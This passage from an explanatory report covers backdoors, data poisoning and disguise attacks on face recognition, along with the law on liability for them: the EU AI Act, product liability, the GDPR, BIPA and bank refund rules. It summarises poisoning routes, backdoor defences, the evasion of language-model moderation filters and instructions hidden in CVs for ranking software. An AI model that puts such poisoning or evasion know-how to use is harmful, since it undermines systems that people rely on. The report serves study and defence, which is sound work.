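Newer methods work better, but each needs something a defender may not have. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a way to search a trained network for the object that triggers its backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct object was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying out the possibilities. A list of five candidates is useful to a company that already distrusts a model, but less useful for showing that a model is safe,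 because the list omitted the real trigger in about a quarter of cases.

Le Roux and colleagues base their defence on the fact that networks learn a simple trigger faster than a face. Early in training, it removes the ten identities that the network is learning most quickly. This eliminated the backdoor in all five network designs they tried, and accuracy stayed normal. Nine of the ten removed identities had no part in the attack, but the only effect on those people was that they were left out of the training set. An attacker might get around the defence with a trigger that takes longer to learn. The defence also works only during training, so it can't help a company that buys a finished model.

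### Shared models and datasets

Many companies that use face recognition buy some or all of its parts. One supplier may collect the pictures, another may train the detector, and a third may combine everything into a product. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, one corrupted component was enough to compromise the system, even if it wasn't the one that compares faces. A bank that carefully tested its embedding network could still install a face detector with a backdoor.

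Each link also gives different people access to the training data. Chen and colleagues considered an employee on a data collection team, who could slip in a few dozen pictures unnoticed. Wenger and colleagues mention paid online workers who contribute or label pictures. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training collections. They add that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route less.

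A poisoned dataset or model can spread to many products if it is popular, but the attacker can't choose which. Someone who wants to enter a particular building would have to find out whether its system uses the poisoned dataset or model, and then enrol an accomplice there. Spammers have an easier task, since almost any filter that learns from incoming mail will also learn from theirs. This may explain why Gmail has faced repeated poisoning attempts, whereas the face recognition results here come from researchers attacking models they had trained themselves.

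Deleting poisoned pictures from a training collection does not remove the backdoor from a network that has already learned from them. The network's owner has to retrain or replace it, and so do companies that built their own products on it, though they may not learn of the problem. A network trained on photographs altered with Fawkes also has to be retrained or replaced, because deleting the photographs does not undo their effect on it.

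### Why victims can't see the cause

Spam filters misclassify legitimate email every day. The sender may never learn that a message went to the spam folder, and a recipient who finds it there can't tell whether an attack or the filter's ordinary training mail caused the mistake.

In face recognition, the victim might be a colleague with access to more rooms than the intruder. The door log would name the colleague instead of the intruder, as with the printed glasses. The colleague can't inspect the training data, and the employer probably can't either if it bought the software. An expert might test the system with new photographs of the colleague and the suspected intruder. Unless the intruder happened to wear the right sunglasses, the system would identify both correctly, and the log would seem to be right.

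## What developers and deployers answer for

US police have wrongly arrested several people, including Christopher Gatlin and Robert Williams, after face recognition searches, even though nobody had attacked the systems. Detroit police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 for stealing watches. A search using a blurry picture from a shop camera had returned his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a set of photographs. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a witness's choice from a photo line-up that directly followed one.

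The rule on line-ups matters because a search returns people who look like the suspect. A witness who picks one of them may only be confirming the resemblance, and officers can mistake that choice for independent evidence.

By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face recognition searches in the United States. Basic police work, such as checking alibis, could have cleared most of those people. Three months later New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Better software might have prevented some of these arrests, but a rule requiring officers to find other evidence first would have done so too.

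### The Rite Aid case

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a similar complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. According to the FTC, staff followed customers, searched them or called the police because of false matches. False alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly White ones.

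The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it, had stored poor-quality pictures and had not tracked false positives. In five days, a single stored picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. No shoplifter could have been in all those stores, so a simple check of the alerts would have revealed the problem. One supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, which gave Rite Aid another reason to run its own tests.

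Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the pictures and any models built from them. The ban has little effect now, because the company closed its last stores in October 2025. The settlement does not bind courts, but it shows that the FTC expects other deployers to test a system with their own cameras, pictures and staff, and to keep checking it afterwards. A deployer that doesn't know how often its system misidentifies honest customers is also unlikely to know how it responds to a disguise.

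### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes defence against adversarial attacks a legal duty, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, these systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", developers, which the Act calls providers, must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

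Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so developers whose face searches resist 60% and 97% of known disguises could both argue that their protection is appropriate. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks that should make them measurable, but the standards are late. The Act does require developers to tell deployers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, so deployers can at least compare products.

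The article also requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to ordinary faults. Faults and attacks can be hard to tell apart, since a dark photograph and a deliberate disguise may cause the same error. Nolte and colleagues note that both hostile and accidental changes can affect a model's inputs or its training data. A developer therefore needs to test for both.

### Which systems count as high-risk

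Whether Article 15 applies usually depends on a list of uses, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces in full. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to read the list. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues write in *AI Act Update* (2026) that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators. The table combines the list with the Commission's examples.

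| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Checking a bank customer's face against a claimed identity | No |
| Checking a passport for morphing at a border | No |
| The same check as part of a visa or asylum decision | Yes |
| Searching camera or web pictures to identify a suspect | Yes |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Marking exams, or watching for cheating during them | Yes |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | No |
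| Filtering abusive comments | No |

The list explicitly excludes verification whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account as examples. The selfie check that the fraudster got past at ABN AMRO would therefore almost certainly fall outside Article 15. The entry on credit scoring doesn't bring the check under Article 15 either, because it exempts software that detects financial fraud.

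Software that checks passports can be high-risk in one use and not in another, even if it makes the same errors in both. The high-risk list exempts the verification of travel documents from its entry on identifying people at borders. But the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classifies a morph detector as high-risk if an authority uses it to decide whether somebody qualifies for a visa, a residence permit or protection.

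Cameras in shops are another borderline case. The Commission places a system that checks visitors at a stadium entrance against a list of banned people outside the high-risk category, because visitors actively step in front of the camera. A system like Rite Aid's, which scanned customers as they walked around, would probably be high-risk. A shop might try to avoid the stricter rules by making everybody stop at a camera by the door.

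The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* excludes software that compares homework with a database to find plagiarism. By the same reasoning, a detector of machine-written essays would probably be excluded. But if a university let the detector's score determine a grade, a student could argue that the software evaluates learning outcomes, which is on the list. Conference peer review is not on the list, although a detector's score can lead to the rejection of a paper.

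Hiring software is harder to exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting files into folders. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude software that scores or ranks people's data from the exemption for narrow tasks, and the Act never exempts software that profiles people. A developer of CV-ranking software would therefore have to consider instructions hidden in CVs as well as ordinary mistakes.

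The guidelines also treat components that work together as one system, so a developer can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. This matters for backdoors because a corrupted face detector can compromise an otherwise sound recognition system. The Act requires most suppliers of such components to agree in writing on what information and access they will give the developer. Amendments passed in 2026 allow fines for breaking this rule.

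### When the rules apply

Developers of high-risk systems have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

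Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. An employer could keep using an old CV-ranking program for years without any duty under Article 15. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban protects people whether or not they alter their photographs, but a regulator still has to enforce it against companies abroad.

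The 2026 amendments also let developers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. This includes developers and deployers of systems that aren't high-risk. A bank therefore has a clearer legal basis for testing whether its liveness check rejects Black customers more often than others.

For content moderation, the EU's Digital Services Act matters more than the AI Act. It requires platforms that remove a post to tell the user why. Larger platforms must also let users complain, and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. So if a toxicity filter on one of these platforms wrongly removes a post, the user can contest the removal, even though the AI Act doesn't treat the filter as high-risk.

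### Liability for defective software

The AI Act provides for fines, but these don't compensate victims. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets some victims claim compensation by treating software, including AI, as a product. The developer is liable if a defect causes certain kinds of damage, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

Poor security can make a product defective. A court considers the safety the public is entitled to expect, foreseeable uses, and legal requirements on cybersecurity that affect safety. If the product keeps learning after its sale, as many spam filters do, the court considers the effect of that learning too. A developer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control.

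If an attacker exploits a weakness that makes a product defective, the victim can still claim full compensation from the developer. The developer may then try to recover money from the attacker.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, or discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself. If an impostor defeats a phone's face lock, deletes the owner's family photographs and empties their bank account, the owner could claim for the photographs but not the money. A victim of helpdesk fraud couldn't use the directive to recover savings lost through an account opened with a false selfie, and a job applicant couldn't use it to claim for a lost place on a shortlist.

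Victims who qualify still have to show a defect and a causal link, but the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence and requires it to presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely. This could help someone harmed by a backdoor that only an expert with the training data could find.

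A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. Published research weakens the defence. After a decade of papers on eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew a printed accessory might do so. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who publishes a model isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells can be.

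EU countries must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably be late. Baird (2026) reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while bills were still before parliament in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't invoke the directive itself against a private company. The new rules apply only to products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Rules from 1985 still cover software sold earlier.

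### Data protection and biometric privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both developers and deployers, and it covers financial loss and distress. It gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, including face templates, even if a company has deleted the photographs. Companies must keep personal data accurate and appropriately secure. A house hunter whose name appears on a fraudulent account can demand to see the bank's records and have them corrected.

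In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a data breach at Bulgaria's tax authority, in which hackers had published the data of millions of people. The court held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage. Victims can be compensated for the fear that somebody will misuse their data, if they can prove that fear.

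The GDPR may also treat a trained model as personal data. In December 2024 the European data protection authorities issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data or identify the people it describes. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run membership inference and model inversion attacks on their own models. But a failed attack is weak evidence of anonymity, because a better method may appear later.

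People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that software makes alone. In another ruling from December 2023, the Court of Justice applied this rule to a credit agency whose scores strongly influenced lenders. For the same reason, the rule might cover a supplier whose software ranks job applicants, even if an employer formally makes the decision.

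The United States has no comparable federal law. The strongest state law is probably the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and to store these scans with reasonable care. Victims can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing any further harm. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same company count as one violation.

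Under Illinois law, a shop that negligently scanned 10,000 customers' faces without consent could owe $10 million. This gives companies a strong incentive to get consent, but not necessarily to make their systems hard to fool. The law also exempts banks covered by federal financial privacy rules, so their customers may have less protection under it than customers of other businesses.

### Who pays for bank fraud

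Payment law determines who bears many of the losses from accounts opened with false selfies. Banks in the EU must usually refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent or committed fraud. Customers have much weaker rights if a caller tricks them into approving a transfer. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a regulation that would require banks to refund customers deceived by callers posing as their bank.

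Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most people tricked into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank has a reason to prevent criminals from opening accounts even if the victims are another bank's customers. The rule doesn't compensate people whose names are on those accounts for the time they spend clearing their records.

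Anti-money-laundering law separately requires banks to know who their customers are and to monitor what they do. On 6 July 2026, the Dutch central bank fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million under this law for weak monitoring of some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024 (DNB, 2026). The man opened his accounts after that period, so the fine wasn't for the selfie fraud.

DNB described five customer files with warning signs such as large cash withdrawals and possible evasion of sanctions against Russia. ABN AMRO often accepted customers' explanations without checking them against objective information, and did not consistently consider the warning signs together. The fine would have been €10 million if the bank hadn't settled.

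Still, the fine is about 650 times what the court ordered the selfie fraudster to repay the bank. If supervisors imposed fines that large for weak face checks, banks would have a much stronger reason to improve them. But the money wouldn't go to victims, and a bank that feared a fine might simply turn away a larger number of honest applicants.

### Foreseeable attacks and imperfect defences

People who want developers and deployers to bear more responsibility argue that these attacks are now foreseeable. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, along with the knowledge and access each one requires. Shanghai prosecutors had described an injection attack on a face check by January 2021. A company that ignores public warnings has chosen to take a risk that usually falls partly on other people. The company also knows more about its system than its customers do and can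 spread the cost of better protection among them.

Opponents of stricter liability reply that a company can know about an attack and still be unable to stop it. The NIST taxonomy describes the limits of existing defences, none of which stops every attack. In the tests at Alibaba, every leading language model missed far more harmful posts after 12 rounds of rewriting. Opponents also argue that the criminal intends the harm and that the company is a victim too. If developers had to pay for every successful attack, some might withdraw useful services or reject many more honest users.

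The argument that the attacker is to blame is weaker than it looks, because the law often holds several people responsible for the same loss, and a convicted fraudster may have no money to pay compensation. The argument that no defence is perfect is stronger, but its strength varies by case. Nobody can guarantee that a toxicity filter will catch a new way of disguising abuse, but a passport chip scan can stop a fraudster who has only copies of documents.

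Some attacks are also easier to foresee than others. By 2025 fraudsters had repeatedly used altered faces to get past remote identity checks. There is much less evidence that criminals have planted a sunglasses-triggered backdoor in a commercial face recognition system, so a deployer has less reason to spend money looking for one.

A general duty to make face recognition harder to fool could also help governments identify protesters, as Albert and colleagues warned. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting the duty to particular uses, such as bank identity checks.

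### Reasonable testing, disclosure and redress

A middle standard would require developers and deployers to test for known attacks, disclose what they find and correct the harm when a system fails. EU law already has a similar standard for AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The 2026 amendments ban these systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the EU's explanation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds, and developers must respond when users report new ones.

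For a bank's face check, this would mean testing the system with blended selfies and injected video before launch, and again when new attack tools appear. The developer would give the bank each attack's success rate and the rejection rates for honest applicants in different groups. The developer could share these rates without revealing how to carry out the attacks.

What counts as reasonable depends on whose losses a bank has to consider. A well-known test from American law treats a company as careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

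B < P · L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that reading passport chips would cost a bank €50,000 a year and prevent 40 fraudulent accounts. Suppose also that each account costs the bank €280, roughly ABN AMRO's average, and one helpdesk fraud victim €2,200, the average in the separate Dutch police investigation.

| Losses the bank considers | Loss prevented per year |
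|---|---|
| Only its own | €11,200 |
| Its own and half the victims' losses, as in Britain | €55,200 |
| Its own and all the victims' losses | €99,200 |

A bank that considers only its own losses would reject the precaution, but a bank that also had to bear half the victims' losses would find it just worthwhile. The example leaves out the trouble caused to people named on the accounts, which would strengthen the case for the precaution. It also leaves out honest customers whose phones can't read a chip, who would need another way to apply.

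Testing and disclosure would have helped in the Rite Aid case, where the alerts showed that something was wrong. They would help less for someone harmed by a well-hidden backdoor. The developer might have run every reasonable test and found nothing, and the colleague whose name appears in a door log would still face an accusation. Redress therefore shouldn't depend on proving that the developer was careless. The employer could refuse to discipline anyone based on a door log alone and look for other evidence, such as camera footage.

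The standard also has to allow for an organization's size. A bank can afford specialist testers, but a small website that buys a toxicity filter can't. The filter's developer is better able to test it and publish the results, while the website can still offer appeals and a way to report missed abuse. For a university, the most useful safeguard may be a fair hearing. Orion Newby won his court case against Adelphi mainly because the university hadn't given him one.

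Current practice is a poor guide to what is reasonable, because many companies may do too little. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked suitable tools to secure their machine learning systems. Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that companies had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to be targets. That is sensible for the company, but it can leave outsiders exposed if an attack mainly harms them. Both studies are old for this field, and companies may have improved since.

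### What researchers owe

Researchers who publish attacks face a similar dilemma, because publishing can warn the public but also help criminals. In ordinary computer security, researchers usually report a weakness to the developer and allow time for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 to see whether researchers who study attacks on language systems do the same.

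None of the papers reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work. Some researchers may have contacted developers without writing about it. Many attacked models they had trained themselves or older public models such as BERT, and it may be unclear whom to contact about those. But papers on newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either.

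A developer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but a weakness in a model may require expensive retraining or have no complete fix. Researchers who wait for a complete fix might therefore never publish. Lent and colleagues still recommend contacting the developer 60 to 90 days before publication, so that it can at least warn customers or limit the risk. They cite a 2024 attack on OpenAI's models as a good example, because the researchers published only after the company had responded.

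Publishing the code for an attack can help criminals, but it also helps defenders, who have less time than attackers to rebuild a method from a written description. No usable code was available for 36% of the papers. Lent and colleagues advise researchers to release their code where appropriate and otherwise explain why they haven't.

They also found that 97% of the papers included English and only one studied a language with very few digital resources, Tibetan. Models can be easier to attack in such languages, which may put their speakers at greater risk. Demonstrating an attack in a community's language can also expose its members to harm, and the researchers recommend consulting the community first.

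The team that fooled two phones and two access control systems with 3D-printed face pieces withheld the manufacturers' names. This made it harder for criminals to choose a target, but it kept the phones' owners from finding out whether they were at risk. Coordinated disclosure would let the manufacturers act before the names became public. If they did nothing, naming the products after a deadline would at least let owners switch to a passcode.
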